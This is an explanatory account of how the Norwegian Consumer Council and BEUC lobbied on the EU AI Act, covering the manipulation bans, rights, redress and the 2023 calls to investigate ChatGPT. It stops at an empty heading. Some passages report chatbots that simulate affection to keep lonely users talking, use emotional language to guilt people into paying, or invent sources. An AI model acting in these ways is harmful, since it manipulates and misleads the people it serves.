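# The Norwegian Consumer Council, BEUC and the EU AI Act

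## The two organisations and the law proposed in 2021

The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet) is a publicly funded body in Oslo that represents consumers in Norway. It belongs to BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, a Brussels-based federation of national consumer groups. Between 2021 and 2024, both pressed for stronger consumer protection in the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The two organisations wanted bans on manipulative AI, rights for individuals, collective redress (legal action by a qualified body, such as a consumer organisation, on behalf of many people) and, after ChatGPT appeared, rules for AI that generates text and images. The Act includes only some of what they asked for. In 2023 they also asked authorities to investigate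 ChatGPT under existing laws.

### Forbrukerrådet

Forbrukerrådet dates from 7 July 1953, according to *Consumer Council of Norway* in Sikt's Norwegian state administration database. It is formally an agency under the Ministry of Children and Families, which appoints its board, and it is funded from the state budget. Yet it has a free and independent position on consumer policy, and the minister bears no constitutional responsibility for its views, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2023* (2024). Its statutes require it to campaign for consumers' interests. When Forbrukerrådet criticises an EU bill, it is therefore not speaking for the Norwegian government.

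An early dispute over eggs settled how far that freedom went. In 1955 Forbrukerrådet bought about 1,000 eggs in three cities to test whether those with the industry's new quality mark were better. Experts found no difference between marked and unmarked eggs in two of the cities, and in Oslo the unmarked eggs were better. A member of parliament who was also a farmer demanded that the consumer minister, Aase Bjerkholt, restrain the organisation. Bjerkholt replied that the statutes gave no ministry the power to instruct it, and that it would lose its value as the consumers' representative if a ministry had that power.

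Forbrukerrådet lacks formal power. It can test products, publish reports, file complaints and lobby, but it cannot fine anyone. Norway's Supreme Court distinguished its work from that of state bodies that issue bans and orders in a 1962 ruling against an importer who had sued over an unflattering article about a lemon drink. A separate agency with a similar name, the Consumer Authority (Forbrukertilsynet), is responsible for enforcement. The Norwegian government's *Norwegian non-paper* of 2025 notes that this agency takes part in the Consumer Protection Cooperation (CPC) network, through which national authorities enforce EU consumer law together.

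The organisation is small compared with the companies it takes on. At the end of 2023 it had 100 employees, and its state grant that year was about 120 million kroner (the annual report gives both 118.8 and 122.6 million). Its director was Inger Lise Blyverket. Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad led its digital policy, and his OECD speaker profile, *Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad*, describes a method that combines targeted research with coalitions abroad. In a typical case, Forbrukerrådet complained to Norway's data protection authority in 2020 that the dating app Grindr was sharing personal data illegally. The authority fined Grindr 65 million kroner, Grindr appealed, and in September 2023 the appeals board upheld the amount. The staff who turned to AI therefore already had experience of using existing law against a technology company and knew how long that takes.

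### BEUC

BEUC takes its initials from its French name, Bureau Européen des Unions de Consommateurs, and was founded in March 1962. In April 2023 it had 46 member groups from 32 countries, according to Foo Yun Chee's Reuters article *Consumer protection bodies urged to investigate ChatGPT, others*. The members handle complaints from the public in their own countries, while the secretariat in Brussels works on EU policy and has considerable access to the European Commission. According to BEUC's *Annual report 2022*, its staff had four meetings with Commissioners that year, 12 with directors-general or their deputies and 163 with other Commission officials, across all subjects.

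Much of BEUC's money comes from the EU institutions it lobbies. Its income in 2022 was €5.97 million, of which 35% came from an EU operating grant, 11% from EU-funded projects, 27% from members' fees and 24% from foundations. BEUC's *Financial Information* states that the organisation takes no corporate funding. The European Commission's web page *European and international consumer organisations* describes cooperation with such federations as essential to good policy-making. EU funding does not appear to have softened BEUC's criticism of the AI Act, though in principle it could. The paper in which BEUC attacked the Commission's draft acknowledges EU co-funding on its cover.

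BEUC's members set its priorities at general assemblies held twice a year, according to its *How we work*. Between assemblies, an Executive of representatives from ten member organisations, elected by the assembly for four years, proposes policy objectives and a work programme and appoints the director, according to BEUC's *Executive*. Forbrukerrådet has a seat on the present Executive, whose term runs to 2029, but this does not show that it had one while the EU was negotiating the AI Act. A BEUC position has the collective backing of the national groups, but it does not show which member argued for which line, and the contacts on BEUC's main AI Act paper were two members of its Brussels staff. Therefore, only what Forbrukerrådet published or signed under its own name can safely count as its own contribution.

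Monique Goyens and Ursula Pachl led BEUC through almost the whole campaign. Goyens was director general for nearly 17 years, until Agustín Reyna took over in June 2024, as BEUC announced that March. Pachl, a lawyer who joined in 1998, was deputy director general from 2010 until the end of April 2024 and oversaw the work on digital rights and enforcement, according to a BEUC notice of April 2024. She had also represented BEUC on the Commission's high-level expert group on AI, according to Principles for Data Economy's *Ursula Pachl (Deputy Director General)*. That group published a definition of AI systems in 2019, and BEUC later saw similarities to it in the Commission's draft.

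### Why a Norwegian body lobbies in Brussels

Norway is not a member of the EU, so it has no commissioner, no members of the European Parliament and no vote in the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states sit. It belongs to the single market through the Agreement on the European Economic Area (EEA), under which it adopts the EU laws that govern the market. A joint committee of the EU and the EEA countries must first add each act to the agreement, and Norway must then put it into Norwegian law, which can take years. Forbrukerrådet (2025) noted in a letter to Meta in May 2025 that the EU's Digital Markets Act, in force in the EU since 2022, did not yet apply in Norway. The content of an act is already fixed when Norway receives it, so anyone who wants a different rule has to seek it from the EU institutions before they adopt the act.

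The Norwegian government can send its views to Brussels in informal papers. A consumer group in Germany or Spain has more leverage, because it can press its own minister, who will vote. Forbrukerrådet has no minister with a vote to press. It can publish research that people elsewhere find useful, talk directly to officials and parliamentarians, and work through a federation whose other members come mostly from countries with votes. It joined that federation, BEUC, in 1994, according to BEUC's *Forbrukerrådet*, the year the EEA Agreement took effect. In 2022, when it published a report on loot boxes (paid mystery packages in video games), 20 BEUC members followed with a joint call for regulation, a pattern that recurs in the AI campaign.

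### How the EU makes a regulation

The Commission drafts the proposal and sends it to the Parliament and the Council, which have equal standing under the ordinary legislative procedure, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Artificial intelligence act*. Each works out its own version of the text. In the Parliament, a committee does most of this work, led by a rapporteur, the member who drafts the amendments, while "shadow" rapporteurs follow the file for the other political groups. The AI Act went first to the committee on the internal market and consumer protection, with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei as rapporteur. The civil liberties committee later joined as co-leader. In the Council, officials from the national governments go through the draft article by article. One 2021 working paper, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes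 I-IV)*, prints the Commission's wording in one column and leaves the next for governments' comments, due by 26 October.

Once the Parliament and the Council each have a position, their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to try to agree on a single text. The Parliament and the Council must then each approve that text. Lobby groups can win amendments most easily while a committee is still drafting. A demand that is in neither the Parliament's nor the Council's version has little chance in the trilogue, because the negotiators bargain mainly over the differences between the two. On the AI Act, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and the negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

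A regulation, unlike a directive, applies in every member state without a national law to carry it out. The Commission chose this form so that definitions and bans would be the same everywhere.

### The proposal of April 2021

The European Commission published its draft on 21 April 2021. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech counted 85 articles and nine annexes in *European Commission Proposes New Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2021). The draft's main legal basis was Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows laws for the working of the internal market. This shaped the whole text, which resembled EU product-safety law, with duties on makers and sellers, checks before sale and inspections afterwards. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the Commission promised to go no further than the "minimum necessary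 requirements" and to place burdens only where an AI system was likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights.

That produced four levels of regulation. At the top, Article 5 banned four practices outright:

- AI that uses subliminal techniques, beyond a person's consciousness, to distort that person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm.
- AI that exploits the vulnerabilities of a specific group due to age or to physical or mental disability, with the same kind of distortion and the same kinds of harm.
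- Social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf, where a score for trustworthiness leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.
- Real-time remote biometric identification, such as live face recognition, by police in publicly accessible places, with exceptions that included searches for missing children and the prevention of terrorist attacks.

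The qualifications narrowed these bans considerably. The first two would not have covered a system that manipulated people into spending money they did not have, unless it also harmed them physically or psychologically. The third would not have covered social scoring by private companies.

Most of the articles applied to high-risk systems, the category below the banned ones. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, or itself a product, that EU law already required an outside body to check, such as certain machinery, toys and medical devices. It was also high-risk if it had a use listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The most important listed use for consumers was probably the assessment of creditworthiness, under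 essential services. The Commission could add uses later, but only within the eight areas.

The provider of a high-risk system was whoever developed it, or had it developed, and put it on the market. Providers would have had to manage the system's risks, train it on data of adequate quality, document it, have it keep logs, design it so that people could oversee it, and make it accurate and robust. Before sale, the system would have had to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. For products, the assessment would be part of the existing outside inspection. For nearly everything on the Annex III list, providers would carry it out themselves. The exception was biometric identification, which would need an outside body unless the provider followed official technical standards in full. National authorities would supervise the market afterwards, and a European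 Artificial Intelligence Board would advise the Commission. Fines for the worst breaches could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

The third level required only disclosure. People had to be told when they were dealing with a chatbot, unless this was obvious, and when a system was reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. Anyone who used AI to make a deepfake, meaning a fabricated image, recording or video that passes for real, had to disclose this. Everything else, including the software that decides what people see on social media, fell into the fourth level, where the draft only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

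All of this depended on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider specifies. The draft had no category for a model that can do many different things, which looked like a minor gap in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT was released.

### The consumer's place in the text

The draft distinguished mainly between providers and "users", a term that can mislead readers today. A user was a person or body that used an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. In practice, as BEUC's *Regulating AI to Protect the Consumer* (2021) pointed out, that meant a business or a public body. The final Act uses the term "deployer" instead. If a software firm sells a credit-scoring system to a bank, and the bank uses it to turn down a loan, the firm is the provider and the bank is the user. The loan applicant, whom the system assesses, is neither.

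The transparency duty for high-risk systems required the provider to give clear instructions and information to the user, which in this example was the bank. No article entitled the applicant to receive an explanation, complain to an authority or seek compensation under the Act. Even the deepfake rule bound only professional users. The direct benefit to consumers was being told when they were talking to a machine or when one was analysing them.

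The Commission answered that existing EU law on data protection, consumer protection and discrimination would continue to apply alongside the Act, and that a separate initiative would deal with liability for damage. BEUC thought the existing laws were inadequate, because the rights to learn about automated decisions and contest them applied only in certain situations.

Whether a member state could fill the gaps with its own law depended largely on the degree of harmonisation. Minimum harmonisation lets member states protect people better than the EU law requires, while maximum harmonisation does not. The draft's first recital, part of the preamble that guides its interpretation, pointed to maximum harmonisation, since it barred member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". The draft defined AI systems broadly,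 but its binding duties covered only a few kinds. Citing the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, BEUC concluded that the Act would stop states from restricting many systems on which it placed no restrictions of its own.

The draft did not ban shops from using cameras to read customers' emotions or list the practice as high-risk, but it did require a notice. BEUC read the draft as preventing national parliaments from banning the practice because of the risks of AI. The memorandum left states some freedom, but its examples were how they organised market surveillance and fostered innovation, neither of which would help customers in those shops. Although Norway is outside the EU, the limit on stricter national rules would also have bound its parliament once the Act became part of the EEA Agreement.

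## Demands for bans, rights and redress, 2021–2022

BEUC's press release *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021) came out on 21 April, the day the Commission published its draft. It contained most of the demands BEUC would make over the next two and a half years. BEUC objected that the draft regulated too few uses of AI, leaving out smart thermostats and risk assessment for health insurance, and that its bans on manipulation ignored financial loss. It also objected that consumers got no right to contest an algorithm's decision and no remedy if something went wrong, and that companies would largely check their own compliance. Monique Goyens said the proposal "misses the mark when it comes to protecting consumers". She argued that people should at least be able to find out how AI set their insurance premium and contest the result.

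BEUC published *AI rights for consumers* in 2019, 18 months before the AI Act was proposed. BEUC set out its full argument on 7 October 2021 in a 36-page position paper covering the draft almost article by article.

### The ban on manipulation

BEUC welcomed banning some uses of AI outright, but objected that the two bans on manipulation would catch very little because both required physical or psychological harm. It wanted to add economic harm. One of its examples was an insurer that uses AI to identify customers who are unlikely to switch and raises their premiums, a practice that financial regulators in Britain and Ireland had investigated. Another was an energy supplier that could use smart-meter data to charge each household most at the hours when it usually uses most electricity. The bans would not have covered either practice, because neither causes physical or psychological harm.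 It is less clear, though, that either is manipulation. The bans concerned AI that distorts behaviour, while an insurer that penalises loyalty takes advantage of what customers already do. BEUC might have needed a separate rule on pricing to stop that.

The draft also covered only techniques used "in order to" distort someone's behaviour, which BEUC read as a requirement to prove intent. EU law on unfair commercial practices and product liability has no such requirement, so BEUC called this a step backwards. It also thought the bans would be unenforceable, because outsiders can rarely prove what a company meant its system to do. One of its examples was stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring another person, which some sellers market as a way to keep track of children. BEUC wanted the bans to cover reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. In July, ANEC (2021), which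 represents consumers in technical standard-setting, had similarly argued that a product should not cause harm in any foreseeable use, whatever its maker intended.

The first ban applied only to "subliminal" techniques, a term the draft did not define. BEUC pointed out that the ban would not cover a person with even a faint suspicion of being manipulated. Much of the pressure people face online is open, such as a website that makes cancelling a subscription so tedious that they give up. BEUC cited research by Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz on dark patterns (designs that push people into choices they would not otherwise make) as evidence that aggressive designs work even when they make people angry. It wanted "subliminal" deleted. *Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation* (2021), by BEUC's German member vzbv, proposed banning AI that uses dark patterns.

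The second ban did not require a hidden technique. BEUC wanted it to cover temporary states such as grief and emotional distress, as well as age and disability. To these, vzbv added exhaustion, physical pain and the influence of medication.

BEUC wrote, for example, that the draft allowed an AI system to exploit someone's gambling addiction in a way likely to cause economic harm. A betting app might learn which customers keep playing after a heavy loss and send them a bonus offer when they are most likely to accept. They can see the offer and know who sent it, so the technique is probably not subliminal, even if they don't know why it came at that moment. A regulator would then have to rely on the second ban and show that the addiction counted as a disability. The operator could reply that its system was meant to sell bets, not to distort anyone's behaviour. Even if the regulator won both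 points, the most obvious harm would be lost money, which the draft did not count.

BEUC was right about a case in which the only harm is financial, but real cases might have been less clear. The World Health Organization classifies gambling disorder as a mental disorder, so a lawyer could have argued that it was a mental disability within the meaning of the ban, and heavy losses can also cause psychological harm. The argument might have worked, but a regulator would have had to prove every element of the ban. In November 2022, shortly before the Council settled its position, BEUC restated its demands in *The limits of the AI Act and why consumers need better protection* (2022), a factsheet with invented cases. It asked for a ban on AI that exploits a tendency to overspend or gamble, which would protect many people who are not addicted.

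### Digital asymmetry and the burden of proof

These amendments reflected a broader idea about who counts as vulnerable. Consumer law has usually treated vulnerability as a trait of particular groups, such as children. BEUC argued that everyone is normally vulnerable online, and called the cause "digital asymmetry". Unlike a shopkeeper, who shows every customer the same shelves, an online trader may know a customer's habits and weak points, and can change what that customer sees from one moment to the next without the customer being able to tell. The term came from a 2021 study by the legal scholars Helberger, Lynskey, Micklitz and Rott. BEUC's *Protecting fairness and consumer choice in a digital economy* (2022) explains that they wrote it for a BEUC research and lobbying project that began in late 2019, so the study is not independent support for BEUC's position.

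BEUC therefore demanded that the burden of proof be reversed. Normally, whoever brings a claim has to prove it. In any dispute with an individual, BEUC wanted the company behind an AI system to prove that it had complied with the bans. The customer of the betting app would then not need access to the operator's model or data, because the operator would have to show how it had chosen who received the offer and when.

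Digital asymmetry is a good argument for that change, since the company holds the evidence. It is less useful for deciding what the law should ban. If everyone online is vulnerable, a ban on exploiting vulnerability could cover much personalised advertising, and BEUC's recommendations set no minimum for the economic harm. In *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act from a consumer policy perspective*, the law professor Christiane Wendehorst also recommended covering other kinds of harm and individual, social and economic vulnerabilities, but only where the harm was significant.

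### Other practices BEUC wanted banned

BEUC wanted the ban on social scoring to cover companies as well as public authorities. It cited an Airbnb patent for a system that rates customers' trustworthiness from their social media and other online data, though it did not claim that Airbnb used the system. BEUC's proposed ban covered any AI that judges people's trustworthiness from their social behaviour or from attributes such as their preferences, emotions or health. Credit scoring also judges trustworthiness, but BEUC accepted it as a high-risk use that the Act should regulate. The wording of the proposed ban did not distinguish credit scoring from the practices it would prohibit.

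BEUC asked for a ban, without exceptions, on private bodies using face recognition and other remote biometric identification in public spaces. For public authorities, it asked the EU only to consider a full ban, although the EU's data protection authorities had called in June 2021 for a general ban in publicly accessible spaces. Forbrukerrådet (2025) later took up the issue itself in its reply to a Norwegian consultation on implementing the final Act. It asked the government to use the freedom the Act leaves to states to ban remote biometric identification, especially for commercial purposes.

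BEUC also wanted to ban AI that reads emotions, except for narrow health and research purposes. Its 2022 factsheet included an invented case in which AI identifies a woman in Poland as sad during video calls, and she immediately starts to see advertisements for medicines to improve her mood. BEUC's other objection was that the technology does not work. It cited a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who concluded that nobody can confidently infer happiness from a smile or anger from a scowl. The two objections are in tension, because software that cannot read moods is a poor tool for exploiting them, though a wrong reading can still do harm if a company acts on it.

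The draft's definition of emotion recognition also had a loophole. It covered only systems that use biometric data, which it defined as data that can identify a person. A shop might not even have had to tell customers about a system that judged their moods without being able to identify them. vzbv's examples were software that analyses cursor movements, or the pitch and speed of a voice.

BEUC's broadest proposal was to ban AI whose scientific validity is unproven or whose claimed benefits have been scientifically debunked. It had in mind products such as software that is supposed to detect character or sexual orientation from a face. But "unproven" could also describe a lot of other new software, and BEUC did not specify how much evidence would be enough.

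### Rights and redress

The draft left enforcement to public authorities, although the Commission had promised in its explanatory memorandum that redress would be possible where AI infringed fundamental rights. BEUC wanted people to be able to act for themselves, with a right to an explanation of how an AI system works and how it reached a result that affects them. They would also have a right to object to a decision that significantly affected them and to have a human step in. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already let people contest some automated decisions, but only when the system had processed their personal data. BEUC wanted the new rights to apply even when it had not.

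If a company broke the Act, consumers could complain to a national authority or go to court, and claim compensation for financial and other damage. Companies would have to set up a complaints procedure and respond quickly. Consumer organisations would be able to represent individuals who asked them to, as the GDPR allows, and bring complaints in the general interest without a named victim. This last power matters more for AI than for most products, because people often do not know that an algorithm has treated them badly.

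BEUC asked for the AI Act to be added to the first annex of the Representative Actions Directive. The directive lets consumer organisations bring collective actions to stop an illegal practice or win compensation, but only over breaches of the EU laws listed in that annex. The Commission had not proposed adding the AI Act. Doing so would take little drafting, and the Commission had included such a provision in its recent proposal for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

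The 2022 factsheet illustrated the point with Felix, an invented German who, like thousands of others, cannot get a credit card because a credit bureau's AI has used poor-quality data. BEUC thought consumers were unlikely ever to be able to bring such cases alone, because they know so much less about the system than the company does. The example is well chosen, because the draft already listed credit scoring as high-risk and had rules on the quality of such systems' data, but Felix could not enforce them.

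### Which systems the Act should cover

BEUC accepted that stricter duties should go with higher risks, but objected to leaving most AI under voluntary codes of conduct alone, arguing that consumers harmed by an AI system do not care which risk category it was in. It wanted every system to meet a set of basic principles, including transparency, fairness, accountability, non-discrimination, safety and reliability. In another case from the factsheet, a home assistant learns that a four-year-old girl likes dares and dares her to put her finger in an electrical socket. BEUC noted that the Act focused almost exclusively on high-risk systems and neglected devices like this one, which a general safety principle would plainly have covered. The proposed fairness principle, however, required AI to be fair to individuals and to society, which was so broad that a company could not easily have known whether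 it complied.

BEUC also wanted a longer high-risk list, above all to include AI that insurers use to set premiums or decide whom to cover. BEUC's Dutch member, Consumentenbond, had reported increases of up to 30% in home insurance premiums for some groups as insurers relied more on data from outside firms, some of it clearly false. In Britain, price comparison sites had shown higher car insurance premiums for people whose names suggested they belonged to an ethnic minority. BEUC feared that, in the longer term, increasingly precise risk assessment would leave some people unable to afford insurance. It also wanted to add payment and debt collection services, while vzbv also listed investment applications and systems that determine access to housing. BEUC objected, too, that the Commission could not add uses outside the eight areas, or add any because of economic harm alone.

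BEUC wanted an outside body to do the conformity assessment for every high-risk system. It saw a conflict of interest in letting providers check their own systems, since they want to sell them as soon as possible. ANEC found that most toys and connected appliances with AI would also need only the manufacturer's own assessment, because lawmakers had designed the existing product rules for mechanical or chemical hazards.

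BEUC's alternative still relied partly on self-assessment, because each provider would first have decided whether its own system was high, medium or low risk. BEUC wanted the assessment results for high-risk systems published in a database, but companies would have had to share the results for other systems only if an authority asked for them. A provider that rated its system too low could therefore have avoided both the outside check and publication of its results.

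In a joint chapter, BEUC and ANEC also tried to limit the role of harmonised standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to show they comply with EU law. They wanted standards to settle only technical questions, not, for example, which kinds of bias the law prohibits. On enforcement, BEUC asked for a body of technical experts to help national authorities, and for a consumer's complaint to be enough to open an investigation. It also wanted authorities to finish their evaluation within six months.

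### The case against these demands

Technology companies also wanted changes, often in the opposite direction. DOT Europe (2021), an association of internet companies, supported the Act's aims but asked in September 2021 for clearer and more focused definitions. It also wanted the EU to drop what it considered impractical rules on training data. The concern about definitions was reasonable, because the draft counted statistical methods as AI and so might have covered quite simple software. BEUC partly agreed, and wanted to keep the broad definition but clarify that tools such as spreadsheets with statistical formulas would not normally fall under it. vzbv defended the definition as it stood, arguing that a law restricted to machine learning would soon be out of date.

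The Commission raised a more serious objection in its explanation of the bans, which appears in Tech Policy Press' *European Commission proposes "first ever legal framework on AI"*. The Commission thought that existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and digital services could cover other kinds of manipulation of adults. If so, there was less need for the AI Act to ban AI that costs people money. BEUC had strengthened this argument by pointing out that the law on unfair commercial practices does not require proof of intent. The betting app might have been illegal under that law even if Article 5 did not apply.

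BEUC answered that existing laws had gaps beyond those in the right to contest decisions. Discrimination law focused on characteristics such as race, whereas an algorithm can sort people by categories not directly connected to those characteristics. BEUC also thought consumer law needed revising for the digital market, with updated concepts of fairness and vulnerability, a longer list of banned practices and a reversed burden of proof. The reply was fair, but in making it BEUC conceded that part of the solution lay outside the AI Act. The disagreement was mostly about whether to write specific bans into the new law or rely on general rules that authorities would apply case by case.

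### The survey

BEUC supported its demands with a survey that nine of its members had conducted in November and December 2019, well before the Commission's proposal. It covered Belgium, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. Agence Europe's *European consumers not very reassured about artificial intelligence* put the total sample at 11,500. BEUC's full report, *Artificial Intelligence*, states that a market research company put 22 questions to online panels of just over 1,000 people in each of Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, and 1,500 in each of the other countries. The four countries with smaller panels also had a postal questionnaire. BEUC's Belgian member analysed the results, which were weighted to match each country's population.

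In Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, 64% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that companies use AI to manipulate consumer decisions. In Denmark, France, Germany, Poland and Sweden, 52% did. Only the second group could answer "no opinion", an option missing from the first group's postal questionnaire, so the gap does not show that the second group was more trusting. Support for a right to refuse automated decisions was also strong, at 77% in the first group and 66% in the second. Respondents were not hostile to AI in general, as 91% thought it would be useful for predicting traffic accidents.

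BEUC was careless with these figures in a highlighted box in its 2021 position paper. It gave 64% and 52% as the shares who believed that companies use AI both to manipulate decisions and to abuse data, but the survey had asked about the two separately. 60% of the first group and 45% of the second agreed that AI would lead to more abuse of personal data.

In *Opaque Poll That Negatively Frames AI Will Scare Europeans and Harm Progress*, Eline Chivot of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that BEUC shared the survey's full results only with its members and that the questions lacked benchmarks. For example, the survey asked about bad service from automated systems but not from human staff. It also asked whether the law was adequate, although only 9% of respondents considered themselves well informed about AI. Chivot took the low trust in privacy protection as a sign that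 the GDPR was not working, and thought it odd to respond with more regulation. The criticism about benchmarks is fair. The survey shows that many people suspected companies of manipulating them, which is relevant to a law meant to create trust, but it cannot show how often companies did so or whether BEUC's amendments would have stopped them.

### Forbrukerrådet's part

BEUC's *Survey* (2020) did not cover Norway, and Forbrukerrådet was not among the nine groups it named. Forbrukerrådet gave its views on the AI Act to the Norwegian government, which was forming a national position. The government invited comments on 26 May 2021, according to the reply from Datatilsynet (2021), Norway's data protection authority. Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet's *Innspill til arbeidet med EUs forslag til KI-forordning* (2021), a list on the website of Norway's digitalisation ministry, names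 Forbrukerrådet and 23 other contributors, including Microsoft's Norwegian branch, but does not describe their arguments.

Other national groups' demands are more clearly documented. In *Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler för artificiell intelligens* (June 2021), BEUC's Swedish member, Sveriges Konsumenter, called for the ban on subliminal techniques to include economic harm. vzbv published its much longer paper in August. Both papers came out before BEUC's position paper and contained several of the same demands. The public record of the campaign in 2021 and 2022 comes mainly from BEUC and gives no basis for crediting any particular demand to Forbrukerrådet.

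## ChatGPT in 2023: calls for investigations and for rules on generative AI

OpenAI, an American company, released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, days before the Council of the EU settled its position on the AI Act. ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video. The draft Act regulated AI systems according to their intended purpose, which suited ChatGPT poorly because people could use it for almost anything, from writing essays to asking for medical advice. BEUC and its members turned first to the authorities that enforced existing law.

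### The calls of March and April

BEUC made its first call on 30 March 2023, after an American group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained about OpenAI to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law. The group asked the FTC to halt further commercial deployment of OpenAI's GPT models until safeguards were in place, according to Meyer's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT faces U.S. FTC complaint, call for European regulators* (2023), an article in Fortune. It also asked for independent assessments of the models before and after release.

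In BEUC's press release *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023), Ursula Pachl called on EU and national authorities for consumer protection, data protection and public safety to investigate immediately. BEUC did not file its own complaint. Pachl relied on the issues in the American complaint and did not name a European law that OpenAI had broken. Her main argument was that the AI Act would take effect only years later and that waiting for it was "not good enough". Forbrukerrådet later estimated that the Act would not apply in full before April or May 2026, even if the negotiators reached a deal by January 2024.

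Niko Härting, a technology lawyer in Berlin, told Fortune there was "no chance" of EU-level regulators acting against OpenAI while the EU was still negotiating the Act. He was predicting how regulators would behave, since existing laws still applied during the negotiations. His prediction did not cover national authorities, which do most of the enforcement of EU data protection and consumer law.

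In April BEUC sent two more specific requests. The first, on 12 April, went to the Consumer Safety Network, which brings together product safety authorities. BEUC asked it to exchange information and investigate the safety risks of these chatbots, especially to mental health. Two weeks earlier, Belgian newspapers had reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot.

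BEUC was asking safety authorities to act under the General Product Safety Directive, which required producers to sell only safe products and allowed authorities to take precautions before there was scientific certainty about a danger. Forbrukerrådet's *Ghost in the Machine* (2023) acknowledged that the directive did not clearly cover software and did not explicitly mention mental health. A new regulation covering both was due to replace it at the end of 2024.

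The second letter, dated 21 April, went to the CPC network and the Commission's justice department. BEUC published it three days later as *Call for action to open an inquiry on generative AI systems* (2023). It concerned the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which prohibits traders from misleading or pressuring consumers into decisions they would not otherwise have made. Foo reported BEUC's warning that chatbots produce text that looks reliable but is often wrong, which can mislead people and lead to deceptive advertising. BEUC considered children particularly vulnerable. It asked the authorities to find out where consumers were encountering these systems and how to prevent harm.

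The directive covers some of these problems more clearly than others. If a shop's chatbot invents a product feature and a customer buys because of it, the shop has probably misled the customer in the ordinary legal sense. A companion chatbot such as Replika is a harder case because it may simulate affection to keep a lonely person talking, without selling anything during the conversation. In guidance from 2021, the Commission treated continuing to browse or scroll as a decision the directive could cover, but that guidance does not bind courts. Forbrukerrådet concluded that many practices designed to hold people's attention were not clearly covered.

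### Ghost in the Machine and the June action

Forbrukerrådet took the lead on 20 June, when it published *Ghost in the Machine* and national consumer groups wrote to their own authorities. BEUC members had supported its loot box report in a similar way the year before. BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) put the number of countries at 14, while news reports put it at 13. BEUC's list has groups in 13 countries plus France, where UFC-Que Choisir supported the action by publishing a warning to consumers. The Star's *Europe, US urged to investigate the type of AI that powers systems* (2023) reported that the groups wrote to consumer, data protection, competition and product safety authorities. The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a forum of European and American consumer groups, also arranged a letter to President Biden.

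The evidence was broader than in April. BEUC's summary of the report mentioned chatbots that cited nonexistent sources, and image generators that sexualised women, particularly women of colour, much more often than men. It also warned that a chatbot using emotional language could make people feel guilty or manipulate them into paying for something. In Forbrukerrådet's *New report* (2023), Finn Myrstad argued that existing laws could deal with many of these problems if authorities had the resources and expertise to enforce them.

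*Ghost in the Machine* is the clearest contribution to the campaign under Forbrukerrådet's own name. Forbrukerrådet's staff wrote it between February and May with contributions from BEUC, an expert at vzbv, civil rights groups and academics, so some of its ideas may have come from them. It came out too late to influence the Parliament's position on the Act, but it could still influence the trilogues. Two committees had approved the compromise text on 11 May, and the full Parliament had adopted its position on 14 June, six days before the report was published.

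The report sets out eight principles for consumer rights. The first is respect for rights that people already have. Four others repeat BEUC's 2021 demands for rights to explanation and objection, compensation, collective redress, and access to authorities and courts. The remaining three are more specific to generative AI. People should be able to have their personal data deleted from a model, and to deal with a human instead of a chatbot where relevant, without paying extra. Companies should set up systems that let people exercise all these rights.

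Forbrukerrådet proposed banning certain manipulative techniques, which could include having chatbots speak in the first person, use emojis or simulate human emotions, with stricter limits for products used by vulnerable groups such as children. This has an advantage over the bans in the Commission's draft, because a regulator can see whether a chatbot claims to be in love without having to prove what its maker intended. But nearly every chatbot says "I", so a general ban on the first person would catch many harmless ones. Forbrukerrådet allowed for this by making the restrictions depend on context and purpose, though it did not define the limits.

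Forbrukerrådet also wanted duties for every company in the chain from training data to consumer. One company may assemble the data, a second may train a general model, a third may adapt it for customer service, and a shop may then put it on its website. The shop cannot correct a bias in data it has never seen, and the original developer may not know that the shop exists. Forbrukerrådet therefore wanted developers to take responsibility for their data and document their design choices, so that companies further down the chain could judge whether a model was suitable. It wanted deployers to assess the risks before using a system, monitor it afterwards, and not use it if they could not reduce the risks to an acceptable level.

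Forbrukerrådet wanted independent researchers and authorities to be able to audit the models, including the training data, how workers had labelled it and how content was moderated. This would have gone much further than having companies check themselves, and would have required OpenAI to disclose information it was keeping secret. Forbrukerrådet expected companies to resist, and cited research by Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, on industry efforts to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act.

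Forbrukerrådet was also worried about the Commission's plan to negotiate a voluntary code of conduct with companies before the Act applied. Because the Commission would also be taking part in negotiations on the Act itself, Forbrukerrådet thought the talks with companies would compromise the Commission's impartiality and give companies such as Google another chance to lobby. Forbrukerrådet preferred authorities to enforce existing law, although a temporary code could have provided some protection in the meantime.

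### What the authorities did

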